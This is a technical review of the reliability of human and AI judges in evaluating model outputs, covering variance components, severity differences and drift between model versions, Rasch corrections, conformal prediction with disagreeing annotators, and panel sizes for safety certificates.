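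In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons, and found mainly that the models shared errors. They calculated the squared difference between each rating and a measure of how much the teacher's pupils had learned, then split the variance of those errors by source. The choice of model accounted for only about 7% and the choice of prompt for about 2%. The largest named share, 19%, came from the combination of model, teaching skill and transcript.

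These percentages describe error against an outside measure, so they do not belong in the same table as the others. The 7% does not show that the models rated well, because a small judge component can result from judges making the same mistake. The models agreed with one another more than with human experts, and keeping only the ratings on which three models agreed often made the ratings a worse guide to learning.

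### The same AI judge on another occasion

A judge's verdicts can change because of chance variation between runs or because the judge has changed. For AI judges, chance variation is usually small. In Sunkavalli's study, variation between repeats of the same request accounted for 7.8% of the variance of a single score, compared with 16.7% for severity and 14.3% for the judge-by-essay interaction.

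Much of this variation came from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Sunkavalli had set it to 0.7. Setting it to zero removed 38% to 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the judge, but moved average severity by at most nine points on a 1,000-point scale.

In Messing's safety study, variation between runs contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the benchmark's average. It was larger for single verdicts and depended on the subject, with a variance of 0.001 for specialised advice and 0.033 for sex crimes. Someone who needs a reliable verdict on one response may therefore still want to repeat the request, even though doing so would barely change the average.

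*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates how a repeat test can make an AI judge look reliable. Kishore generated the data by computer, so the variance shares are only illustrative, although the abstract reads as if real models had rated 120 requests by learners of English. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt agreed at about 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the generalizability coefficient for a single run was only 0.74 once other models and wordings counted as equally acceptable.

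Changes to the model itself are a much bigger problem. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Brazilian essays and found that severity shifted in every pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the essays 45 points higher on average than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 scored them 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was 125 points more lenient than Nova Lite. Llama 4 Maverick was 71 points stricter than Llama 3.3, and Claude Opus 4.6 was 19 points stricter than Opus 4.5.

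All the models ran on one commercial platform, so changes to its software may have contributed to these shifts. Whatever the cause, a coverage guarantee calibrated on the old version no longer applies to the new version's verdicts.

In four of the five pairs, the judge's agreement with human scores changed along with its severity. Sunkavalli had expected only severity to change. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. A safety team would probably need more items, because a yes-or-no verdict carries less information than a score out of 1,000.

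The old judge may not be available for comparison. The provider withdrew Sunkavalli's access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study. A company that loses access this way can't check how the judge named in its guarantee would evaluate a new output.

### Severity and halo compared with trained examiners

The 12 judges in Sunkavalli's study differed in average severity by up to 219 points out of 1,000, but their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so someone choosing a judge by correlation alone would see little difference between them. On four sets of English essays, the average scores of two trained examiners differed by about 1% of the scale, while the AI judges' averages spanned 15–33%. A range over 11 judges is naturally wider than a gap between two people, so Sunkavalli also compared the standard deviations of severity, which were 8 to 15 times as large for the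 AI judges as for the examiners.

The same study looked for *halo*, the tendency of a judge's overall impression to affect scores for separate qualities such as grammar and argument. When AI judges and people scored the same qualities in the same essays, no AI judge showed more halo than the more affected of the two examiners. An initial comparison had suggested that AI judges showed more halo than trained people, but it used different essays and marking schemes for the two groups. Sunkavalli considers the question open. For six of the cheaper judges, asking about each quality in a separate request roughly halved the halo. The same approach might help with safety labels that combine several criteria, such as accuracy and potential for harm.

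### Human judges in hospitals

Human judges can differ far more than the essay examiners did. Kreiter, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments*, analysed ratings of 299 medical students in emergency departments. Three doctors rated each student at the end of two separate shifts. The student accounted for 23% of the variance in a single rating, the judge for 59% and the occasion for 18%.

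Two ratings of a student by the same doctor would therefore have a correlation of about 0.8, but two ratings by different doctors would have a correlation of only about 0.24. Most of the consistency in one doctor's ratings of a student reflects the doctor's opinion rather than the student.

The 59% combines the doctors' general severity with their disagreement about particular students. The study cannot show which was larger, because different students had different doctors. Kreiter and colleagues consider the disagreement more worrying, because it could mean that the doctors were assessing different qualities or responding to a student's personality. The 18% is an imperfect measure of a judge's inconsistency, because on another shift the student treated other patients and may have performed better or worse. A safety judge, by contrast, can look at exactly the same output twice.

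In a respiratory nursing programme, by contrast, judges appeared to make almost no difference. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Entrustable Professional Activities Framework* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,392 ratings of 30 nurses by five assessors over 12 weeks. The assessor accounted for 0.14% of the variance of a single rating, and the nurse-by-assessor interaction for 0.15%. The nurse accounted for 18% and the week for 10%. The nurses were learning, so part of the 10% was probably real improvement.

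Training may explain some of the contrast. The assessors all had more than ten years of experience and had discussed sample cases together before they began. Their scale was also defined by how much supervision a nurse needed, which is less open to personal interpretation than a scale from "unacceptable" to "exceptional".

But He and colleagues do not show that two assessors would agree about the same performance. For the routine weekly ratings, each nurse had one assessor at a time, and the assessors rotated every two weeks. Over the 12 weeks, no assessor was much stricter than another or consistently favoured particular nurses. Any disagreement about a single procedure would have been part of the residual, which also included differences between patients and tasks and made up 65% of the variance. The study is therefore good evidence that training can equalise average severity, but much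 weaker evidence that it prevents disagreement about individual items.

### Correcting for severity

If judges differ mainly in severity, an analyst can estimate how strict each one is and adjust their verdicts. The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models for test answers. For a yes-or-no verdict, its simplest form is

log(P(accept)/P(reject)) = quality of the output − severity of the judge.

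Suppose one judge is one unit stricter than another on this scale. If the lenient judge would accept an output 50% of the time, the stricter judge would accept it 27% of the time. If the lenient judge would accept it 99% of the time, the stricter judge would accept it 97% of the time. For ratings with several levels, the model adds a threshold for each step from one level to the next.

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the model to a public OpenAI dataset in which 15 trained people rated summaries of news articles from 1 to 7. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also tended to stay in the middle of the scale (*centrality*). The model can correct for this by giving each rater separate thresholds.

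Adjusting for the raters changed the ranking of the systems that wrote the summaries. The adjusted ranking is tentative because Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish could not estimate a single model covering all the systems. They fitted a separate model for each system instead, and scores from separate fits may not be fully comparable.

The correction requires judges to rate some of the same items, or to be linked through other judges who do. If judge A rates one batch and judge B another, a low average for A's batch could mean that A is strict or that the outputs are bad. A calibration set rated by one judge has the same problem. The model also measures severity only relative to the other judges, so if all 15 raters were too lenient, the adjusted scores would be too high.

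People differ in how readily they see harm. *VetScore* (2026) uses a Rasch model to separate the potential harm of each claim in an answer about animal health from each annotator's sensitivity to harm. But an annotator who is sensitive to one kind of harm may be less sensitive to another, and a single sensitivity score for each annotator would hide this.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, found such differences among nine AI judges of hate speech. They placed the judges on a scale that earlier researchers had built from the ratings of more than 11,000 people. The judges differed from people in overall severity, but the size of the difference also depended on the question, the order of the questions and the group a comment targeted. A scale built from the AI ratings alone ranked comments in nearly the same order as the human scale. However, the judges needed much stronger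 evidence than people did before marking a comment as dehumanising, violent or genocidal, so a correction based on a judge's average over all the questions would leave that judge too lenient on the worst comments.

Severity can also change with the quality of the work. Compared with the examiners, AI judges were harsher on good essays than on weak ones in two of Sunkavalli's four sets of English essays. The pattern was absent in the third set and reversed in the fourth, so a correction estimated on one task may not work on another.

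To test a simple correction, Sunkavalli estimated each judge's average severity from 100 essays with human scores, then subtracted it from that judge's scores on other essays. This reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. A more flexible correction, which also stretched or compressed the scale, brought it down to 154. Most of the error remained, although some of it came from the human scores, which were not perfectly reliable.

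The effect on pass/fail decisions was larger. With a pass mark of 600 and no correction, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays, judged by their human scores. Subtracting its average severity reduced these wrong failures to 10% but raised wrong passes from 1% to 16% of essays. In a safety test, wrong passes would be unsafe outputs that the corrected judge counted as safe.

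## Calibrating a guarantee on several judges

Judges who label the same items will disagree about some of them, even after an analyst corrects for severity. The analyst then has to specify whose acceptance the guarantee covers. It could be acceptance by a majority of the panel, by one judge drawn at random, or by nearly every judge.

### Majority, random judge or nearly everyone

Suppose three judges each label the same nine answers to calibrate the claim filter. A judge's score for an answer is the lowest threshold at which that judge would accept the filtered answer.

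| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Judge B | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Judge C | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Middle score | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Highest score | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

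For an 80% guarantee with nine answers, split conformal prediction sets the threshold at the eighth smallest score. At least two of the three judges accept an answer once the threshold reaches the middle of its three scores, so the majority target uses the nine middle scores and gives a threshold of 0.60. All three accept an answer once the threshold reaches its highest score, so the unanimous target uses the nine highest scores and gives 0.85. For a judge drawn at random, the analyst can pool all 27 scores and take the 24th smallest, which is 0.75.

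At the majority's threshold of 0.60, judge A accepts eight of the nine answers, B accepts seven and C accepts six. All three accept only five. If a majority of three judges accepts 90% of outputs, a randomly drawn judge may accept as few as 60%, because exactly two judges might accept each of those outputs and none might accept the rest. The random-judge target gives more protection. If the average judge accepts 90%, the three judges make 30 rejections per 100 outputs. These could be two rejections each for 15 outputs or one each for 30, so the majority accepts at least 85% and all three accept at least 70%.

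Teams often take the vote on each claim instead of on the whole answer, which is even more lenient. If each of three judges rejects a different claim, every claim still has a majority, and the answer counts as correct even though no judge would have accepted it as a whole.

The right target depends on how people will use the outputs. A hospital where the pharmacist on duty reads each answer needs the random-judge target. A company whose review board votes on complaints could reasonably choose the majority target. The strictest target suits outputs that many people will see, if any one of them might object. However, this target depends on the size of the panel, because adding a judge can raise the highest score but never lower it.

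The ordinary rank argument applies to the majority and strictest targets because each answer still has one score. Pooling gives each answer three scores, and these are not exchangeable with a new answer's single score.

### Monte Carlo conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Roy and colleagues, 2023) introduces Monte Carlo conformal prediction, a method for the random-judge target. It is called Monte Carlo because it draws labels at random, and it can be used with a classifier that returns a set of possible labels.

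1. Turn the experts' opinions on each calibration item into a probability for each label. If three of five doctors say eczema and two say psoriasis, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4.
2. Draw m labels for each item from these probabilities. With m = 10, the item above might enter the calibration set six times as eczema and four times as psoriasis.
3. Compute the score of every labelled copy, so that n items give m × n scores.
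4. Take the score at rank ⌈(1−α) × m × (n+1)⌉ as the threshold. With n = 50, m = 10 and α = 0.10, that is the 459th smallest of 500.
5. For a new item, return every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

With one label drawn per item (m = 1), this is ordinary split conformal prediction on randomly chosen opinions, and the full 1 − α guarantee holds. But redrawing from the same opinions could give quite a different threshold. Drawing more labels per item reduces this variation, and Stutz and colleagues found that it helped most with small calibration sets.

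The only change a claim filter would need is for the analyst to draw one judge for each answer and use that judge's verdicts on all its claims, rather than draw a verdict separately for each claim, because a judge who rejects one claim in an answer may be more likely to reject the next.

The guarantee applies to a label drawn from the opinions that experts would give on the new item, and it holds on average over items. If opinion on an item divides 60 to 40, the returned set may contain only the more popular label. The result also depends on how the analyst combines the opinions in step 1, which can be done in more than one way when experts each give several answers.

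### Dermatologists who disagree

Stutz and colleagues tested the method on 1,949 cases of skin disease, each with up to six photographs. Dermatologists had picked the conditions they thought plausible from a list of 419 and ranked them. A first choice counted 1, a second choice 1/2, a third 1/3 and so on, with ties sharing the weight of their rank. If one doctor ranks eczema first and psoriasis second, and another lists only psoriasis, eczema gets 1 and psoriasis gets 1.5. Dividing by the total of 2.5 gives probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6.

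The researchers first used the usual calibration method, which takes only the top condition for each case as the "voted" label. They set a target of about 73% (72% in the abstract) because the classifier's three best guesses included the voted label about that often. The resulting sets contained the voted label at the target rate but covered only 62% of the dermatologists' weighted opinion. In one case, the set left out melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, although dermatologists had listed it.

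Monte Carlo calibration with ten draws per case raised coverage of the weighted opinion to the 73% target, on average over 100 random splits. Taking the judges' disagreement into account also increased the average set size from 2.66 conditions to 4.57, so a doctor who uses the tool has to consider almost two more conditions per patient.

Einbinder and colleagues found the reverse in their CIFAR-10H experiment, where calibrating on single people's labels covered the majority label more often than necessary. Because individual opinions vary more than majority opinions, calibrating on individuals is usually safe for a user who cares about the majority. Calibrating on the majority can leave coverage too low for a user who has to satisfy individuals.

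The method needs several opinions per item, but many datasets record only one. Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, use the method to predict the range of scores that reviewers might give a research paper and the strategies a tutor might choose. Where the data contain only one label per item, they use ordinary calibration instead, and they urge other researchers to collect more labels.

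### Why the proven level drops to 1 − 2α

When m is 2 or more, the theorem promises only 1 − 2α, so a 90% target comes with a proven level of 80%. The reason is easiest to see with p-values. Take one round of draws, with one label per calibration item, and a candidate label for the new item. Its p-value is

(1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score)/(n + 1).

A small p-value means the candidate's score would be unusually high. Keeping every label with a p-value above α is the same as applying the usual threshold. The correct label has a p-value of α or less with probability at most α. Monte Carlo conformal prediction averages the p-values from the m rounds and keeps the labels whose average is above α.

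The average of valid p-values is not always valid. Suppose one p-value, p, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a second equals 0.2 − p when p is below 0.2 and equals p otherwise. The second has the same distribution as the first, so each is valid by itself. But their average is 0.10 whenever p is below 0.2. With α = 0.10, a method that relied on the average would exclude the correct label 20% of the time.

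That example is the worst case. *Combining p-values via averaging* (Vovk and Wang, 2012) cites Ludger Rüschendorf's result that twice the average of p-values is always a valid p-value, and that no smaller factor works in general. Exchangeability among the p-values does not allow a smaller factor, according to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024), and the pair in the example is exchangeable.

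In practice, the p-values from different rounds share the same items and the same new score, so they mostly rise and fall together, and their average behaves much like a single p-value. Stutz and colleagues observed average coverage close to 1 − α but could not prove it.

An analyst who needs a proven 90% guarantee can run the method with α = 0.05. Stutz and colleagues offer a second version that sets aside some calibration items to learn how the averaged p-values are distributed. It guarantees (1 − α)(1 − δ), where δ is the chance that the estimated distribution is too far off. It requires a safety margin of √(ln(2/δ)/(2k)) on the p-values, where k is the number of items set aside. If δ = 0.05, this margin is below 0.10 only when k is at least 185. With fewer items and α = 0.10, this version returns every label, so it is useless with a calibration set of 50.

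### Averaging e-values instead

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction*, recover the full 1 − α guarantee by replacing p-values with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative quantity with an expected value of at most 1. Large values count as evidence against a candidate label. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, however strongly they depend on one another, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values.

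For each round of draws, the method divides the new item's score by the average of all n + 1 scores, including the new one. If we did this for every item in the round, the n + 1 ratios would average exactly 1. Exchangeability makes the new item equally likely to have any of these ratios, so its expected ratio is 1. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with an expected value of 1 is 10 or more at most 10% of the time. For a 90% guarantee, the method therefore keeps every label whose average ratio across rounds is below 10.

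Ten times the average is a very generous limit. In the example with nine answers and three judges, the limit for an 80% guarantee is five times the average. No confidence score between 0 and 1 would reach that limit, so the filter would have to delete every claim. A different score could do better, and Gauthier and colleagues call the choice of score an open challenge.

Gauthier and colleagues compared the two approaches on 857 pictures from CIFAR-10H that people had found ambiguous, with a coverage target of 70%. With 20 labels per picture, the e-value sets covered about 90%. The p-value sets were smaller and covered about 70%, although the theorem guarantees only 40% at this setting. Halving α would raise the p-value method's guaranteed coverage to 70% and its actual coverage to about 85%, which is still no further above the target than the e-value sets. For this problem, halving α looks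 like the better way to guarantee 70% coverage. Gauthier and colleagues say that nobody yet knows why the p-value method covers so much more than its theorem guarantees.

### Covering the whole spread of opinion

A user may want to know how many judges would object, which a set of labels does not show. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier, 2024) shows how to predict a *credal set*, a collection of probability distributions that should contain the true distribution of opinion. For a yes-or-no safety verdict, the prediction could be "between 73% and 97% of judges would call this output safe".

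Here each calibration item is labeled with a distribution, such as 80% safe and 20% unsafe. A model predicts this distribution, and the item's score is the distance between the predicted and recorded distributions. The usual rank rule sets the threshold. If the threshold is 0.12 and the model predicts that 85% of judges would say "safe", the credal set runs from 73% to 97%.

This could support the strictest target, for instance by releasing an output only if its whole interval lies above 80%. But the 90% guarantee holds on average over all outputs, so the error rate could be higher among the released ones.

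Javanmardi and colleagues tested the method on ChaosNLI, a set of sentence pairs, each with 100 people's judgments of whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They used 500 pairs for calibration and 500 for testing. Average coverage over ten random splits met or exceeded the target. Caprio, Stutz and Li (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, also build credal sets with conformal methods. They use these sets to produce smaller sets of labels than classical conformal prediction does, and to separate uncertainty due to real ambiguity from uncertainty due to the model.

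Few safety teams can afford 100 judges per item. With five judges, the recorded share who accept an output can only be a multiple of 20%. If 90% of all possible judges would accept an output, there is a 59% chance that all five do. The guarantee then covers the share that another five judges would record, which is much noisier than the share among all possible judges.

Javanmardi and colleagues need a *bounded-noise* condition to cover the true distribution. For every item, the score computed from the recorded distribution must be within ε of the score computed from the true one, with probability at least 1 − δ. The analyst then calibrates at the stricter error rate (α − δ)/(1 − δ) and adds ε to the threshold. With α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, this rate is about 5.3%.

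With few judges, ε has to be large. Suppose opinion on an output is evenly split and the model correctly predicts this. Five randomly chosen judges will all agree 6.25% of the time, which puts the recorded share 50 percentage points from the true one. With δ = 0.05, ε therefore has to be more than 0.5, and an interval that wide on each side of an even split includes every possible share. With 100 judges, ε would be about 0.10. Javanmardi and colleagues leave open how to choose ε and δ in practical problems.

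The results were more encouraging in their simulations, which estimated each distribution from 1, 5, 10 or 100 random draws. Without any correction, the credal sets covered the true distribution at least as often as intended in almost every setting. Random noise mostly made the sets larger, much as label noise did in the simpler methods. However, the draws came from the true distribution, so the simulated judges had no shared habits.

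### When judges hide their doubts

Shared habits caused problems in a study of radio galaxies, which emit strong radio waves from jets on either side of the centre. In *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification*, Walls, Barry and colleagues (2026) wanted to sort 1,256 images into three types. Type I galaxies fade away from the centre, type II galaxies have bright spots at their outer ends, and hybrids look like type I on one side and type II on the other. Eight astronomers supplied 4,641 labels. With the dataset's original labels, this made an average of 4.7 per image, about as many as in earlier work with the method.

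Several of the astronomers said afterwards that they had chosen type II when an image was too blurred to decide. This was sensible because only very luminous galaxies are visible at great distances, and type II galaxies are usually more luminous. But people following the same rule can all agree on an image that none of them could classify. The recorded labels showed clearly less disagreement about galaxies that the majority called type II than about those it called type I.

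Monte Carlo conformal prediction can account for disagreement among judges only if it was recorded. If an ambiguous image has a unanimous label, its score may be too low, which would make the threshold too low and the sets too narrow. Walls and colleagues think this may have caused their sets to cover the true types less often than promised. They could not measure any shortfall because nobody knows the true types, and a held-out test against the same astronomers' labels would not reveal it.

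Their method should otherwise have been cautious. They took the highest p-value from 100 rounds of draws instead of the average, so a label is kept if any one round would keep it. This restores the full 1 − α guarantee, but the guarantee is still about the recorded opinions.

The one visible symptom was a jump in set size. At a target of 84%, almost every set contained a single type, while at 85% many contained two or three. Walls and colleagues attribute the jump to the many ambiguous images with nearly identical scores, though the dataset was also small.

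A labelling guide for safety judges could easily have the same effect. The filter will be too loose if the guide tells everyone to mark doubtful outputs as safe, and stricter if it tells them to mark those outputs as unsafe. Either way, the verdicts will look unanimous and hide the doubt. Walls and colleagues suggest asking annotators how confident they are and using the answers to weight their labels. This takes little extra effort, and a safety team could do it too.

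### The Ghost Annotator

Conformal scores can also show which judges a model disagrees with. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) compares four small open language models with human judges on four datasets of online comments, covering hate speech, violence, offensiveness and unacceptable content. Its method is a diagnostic and has no coverage guarantee.

Each judge's label for each comment gets its own score. The score is high when the model gives that label a low probability, and higher still when the model is confident in one other label. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.80 to "not offensive" on a five-point scale and 0.05 to each of the other points. The score is 0.01 for a judge who chose "not offensive" and 0.31 for a judge who chose any other point. The quartiles of a judge's scores form a profile of that judge.

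A *ghost prediction* is a label from the model that no human judge gave to the comment. Lai and colleagues treat the model's scores on these predictions as the profile of a "ghost annotator" and compare it with the human profiles. The smaller models were more confident overall, but the larger models were more confident on ghost predictions. High confidence is therefore a poor sign that at least one person would agree with the model.

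The number of ghost predictions depends partly on the size of the panel. All four models made the fewest ghost predictions on the dataset with about 32 judges per comment. The other datasets had about six, and a seventh judge might well choose a label that the first six did not.

Lai and colleagues also compared ten demographic groups of judges in the dataset with the larger panels, calculating what share of each group was among the quarter of judges closest to the model. Using profiles of the models from the other three datasets, they found the lowest share, about 21–22%, among men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa, and the highest, 28–29%, among women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. They suggest that the models learned the same bias from similar training text.

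The evidence for that explanation is weak. The shares were almost identical for all four models, which might mean that a three-number profile is too coarse to distinguish them. When the profiles came from the same dataset as the judges, the share for the young African men ranged from 13% to 27% across models. The general approach still seems useful, because a team that keeps each judge's verdicts separate can check whether its system mostly fails the same few people.

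### Judges outside the panel

All the coverage guarantees for several judges assume that the next opinion comes from the same source as the recorded ones. If every item goes to new judges from a large pool, the source is that pool, and a random-judge guarantee extends to its other members. If the same five people label everything, they are the source, and drawing 100 labels per item from their verdicts makes the threshold more stable but adds no information about a sixth person.

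Suppose two systems are each calibrated on a panel of five judges. After calibration, the members of the first panel would accept 96%, 94%, 92%, 88% and 80% of outputs, an average of 90%, while every member of the second would accept 90%. Both systems meet a 90% random-judge guarantee, but the first is much riskier for a hospital that brings in its own reviewer, who may be as strict as the judge who accepts only 80%. The guarantee does not reflect the spread in the first panel's acceptance rates, which have a standard deviation of about six percentage points.

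## How many judges a certificate needs

A certificate reduces a system's behaviour to one number, its failure rate. An analyst can use a D study to work out how precisely a planned panel would estimate that rate, and so how many judges to hire. A buyer who worries about one unusually strict reviewer needs a different calculation, and the answer can be very different.

### The variance of an estimated failure rate

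Suppose each of n_j judges labels the same n_i outputs n_o times, recording 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimated failure rate is the average of these verdicts. Under the additive model, each verdict is the overall rate plus an item effect, a judge effect, an item-by-judge interaction and a residual.

Averaging reduces each kind of effect according to how many separate ones the data contain. There are n_i item effects, n_j judge effects, n_i × n_j interactions and n_i × n_j × n_o residuals. The effects are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

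variance = σ²(item)/n_i + σ²(judge)/n_j + σ²(item×judge)/(n_i n_j) + σ²(residual)/(n_i n_j n_o)

The number of items does not appear in the second term, so labelling more outputs never shrinks it.

A hypothetical system fails 5% of the time by the average judge's standard, so a single yes-or-no verdict has a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. In this example, items contribute 0.0200 of that variance, judges 0.0004, the item-by-judge interaction 0.0150 and the residual 0.0121. Although the judge component is less than 1% of the total, its square root is 0.02, so the failure rates that different judges would report have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

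If one judge labels 1,000 outputs once, the usual standard error is √(0.0475/1,000), or 0.69 points. The full formula gives

0.0000200 + 0.0004000 + 0.0000150 + 0.0000121 = 0.0004471,

and a standard error of 2.11 points. The component that was under 1% of the variance of a verdict is 89% of the variance of the average. In Messing's safety data, too, the choice of judge was the largest source of variance in the average.

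| Design | Verdicts | Standard error (points) | 95% upper limit if the estimate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 judge, 1,000 outputs | 1,000 | 2.11 | 8.5% |
| 1 judge, 1,000 outputs, five times each | 5,000 | 2.09 | 8.4% |
| 1 judge, 10,000 outputs | 10,000 | 2.01 | 8.3% |
| 10 judges, the same 1,000 outputs | 10,000 | 0.79 | 6.3% |

The upper limits are one-sided and add 1.645 standard errors to the estimate. An analyst who ignored the judge component would report 6.1% for the first design and 5.4% for the third.

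Ignoring differences in severity between judges also makes the certificate much riskier than it looks. Suppose the limit is a 5% error rate and the system's true rate is exactly 5%. A test with a 5% risk of wrongly passing a system should pass this one one time in twenty. With 1,000 outputs and the usual standard error, the system passes if the judge reports an error rate of at most 3.9%. If judges' severities are roughly normal, this happens about 30% of the time. With 10,000 outputs, the cutoff rises to 4.6% and the system passes about 43% of the time. The larger test is worse because adding outputs reduces the margin of error without reducing the variation between judges.

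The analyst can also use the formula to find how many judges a target standard error requires. A standard error of 1 point requires six judges on 1,000 outputs. Half a point requires 86 judges on 1,000 outputs, or 18 on 10,000, so the number of outputs matters again at that precision. Halving the standard deviation between judges, perhaps by training them, reduces the judge term as much as using four times as many judges.

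### Dividing the same work among more people

Ten judges can divide the outputs among themselves without increasing the total number of verdicts, provided the analyst assigns the outputs at random. Each of these designs uses 1,000 verdicts and the same hypothetical components.

| Design | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 judge labels 1,000 outputs | 2.11 |
| 10 judges all label the same 100 outputs | 1.63 |
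| 5 judges all label the same 200 outputs | 1.44 |
| 10 judges label 100 different outputs each | 0.93 |
| 1,000 judges label one output each | 0.69 |

The last row gives 0.69 points, the figure that the one-judge analyst wrongly reported. The usual formula is right when every verdict comes from a different judge.

Having several judges label the same output is a poor use of their time for estimating a failure rate. But it is the only way to see which outputs they disagree about and to separate the judge-by-output interaction from differences between outputs. A sensible compromise would be to divide most of the outputs among the judges and have them all label a small shared set.

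### The price of not knowing how much judges differ

So far we have assumed the analyst knows the variance components. In practice the analyst has to estimate the judge component from the panel itself, and the estimate is poor when the panel is small. The usual remedy is to replace 1.645 with a larger multiplier from the t distribution, chosen according to the number of judges. The following limits assume 1,000 shared outputs, an estimate of 5%, and a panel whose estimated standard error happens to be correct.

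| Judges | Limit if the components are known | Limit if the panel has to estimate them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5% | Impossible to calculate |
| 2 | 7.5% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 7.2% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 6.5% |
| 20 | 6.1% | 6.1% |

The last column is slightly too cautious, because it treats the well-measured item component as uncertain too. Even so, two judges are barely better than one for this purpose, while five remove most of the penalty. In Kishore's simulated example, three AI models gave an estimated severity variance of 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136, so the upper end is more than fifty times the estimate.

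The ten judges who split 1,000 outputs do fairly well by this measure. The analyst can compute the standard error directly from their ten failure rates, and the resulting limit would typically be about 6.7%.

The formula also assumes that the judges' effects are independent. AI judges tend to make the same mistakes, and a panel of 32 matched the spread of human opinion only about as well as two to four randomly drawn human labels per item would, according to Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*

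### The single-judge ceiling

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applied the same algebra to tests that compare AI systems. Nine AI judges scored the answers of 42 systems (14 language models with three prompt settings each) from 0 to 5, repeating each judgment three times. The study used about 350,000 judgments. The questions came from three chatbot benchmarks (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and from a set that Anand had screened for questions that separate good systems from bad ones.

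What matters in a comparison is the *system-by-judge interaction*, a judge's lasting tendency to favour particular systems. Its term in the error variance is σ²(system×judge)/n_j, again without the number of items. With one judge and unlimited questions, the generalizability coefficient therefore approaches a ceiling:

σ²(system) / (σ²(system) + σ²(system×judge))

Anand calculated the ceiling for each set of questions, and the number of judges needed for a coefficient of 0.8 with 30 questions.

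| Questions | Ceiling, all nine judges | Judges needed | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 25 | 0.80 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 7 | 0.83 | 3 |
| Screened set | 0.75 | 2 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 2 | 0.92 | 1 |

The full panel included a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a second copy of a judge already on it. Anand treats the six current models as the realistic set of judges, which is fair, since nobody would use the weak judge in practice. But that choice alone cuts the number of judges needed for MT-Bench from 25 to 5, so a statement that "five judges are enough" means little without a description of the judges. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% interval for the MT-Bench ceiling with six judges runs from 0.68 to 0.87.

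Near a ceiling, small gains in the coefficient take many more questions. Anand repeated the MT-Bench test with the benchmark's own scoring instructions. The ceiling for one judge was then 0.798, so no number of questions would bring the coefficient to 0.80. Reaching 0.75 took 77 questions with one judge and 30 with two. Reaching 0.78 took either 209 questions with one judge or a panel of three judges.

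The scoring guide made a large difference. On the same questions and with the same eight judges, a generic guide had a ceiling of 0.62 and required 18 judges. MT-Bench's own guide, which has a 10-point scale and reference answers for some questions, required three. A safety team should probably improve its labelling guide before it pays for a larger panel.

Anand also worked out how to divide a fixed number of judgments per system. For MT-Bench, the best use of 120 judgments was four judges on 30 questions, and the best use of 1,080 was ten judges on 108 questions. Repeating a judgment was never worthwhile. The variation between repeats was hard to measure because the service that relayed the requests at first returned a stored copy of the earlier answer for 99.8% of them, which could have made the judges seem perfectly consistent.

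These ceilings are too optimistic for a certificate because Anand's formula uses relative error, which leaves out judges' severity. A limit on the failure rate requires absolute error, which includes it.

High reliability also does not ensure accuracy. On a set of news summaries, going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised the reliability coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with three experts' ordering of the systems rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

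#### When one judge is enough

The best evidence against large panels comes from the same paper. Anand had four judges compare each of 12 systems with the same baseline model on 24 questions, choosing the better of two answers each time. The ceiling rose to 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1, and a single judge was enough. Judges who disagree about what deserves a 4 can still agree about which answer is better. Only 11 systems remained in the final analysis, but even the bottom of the interval is higher than any ceiling for scores from 0 to 5.

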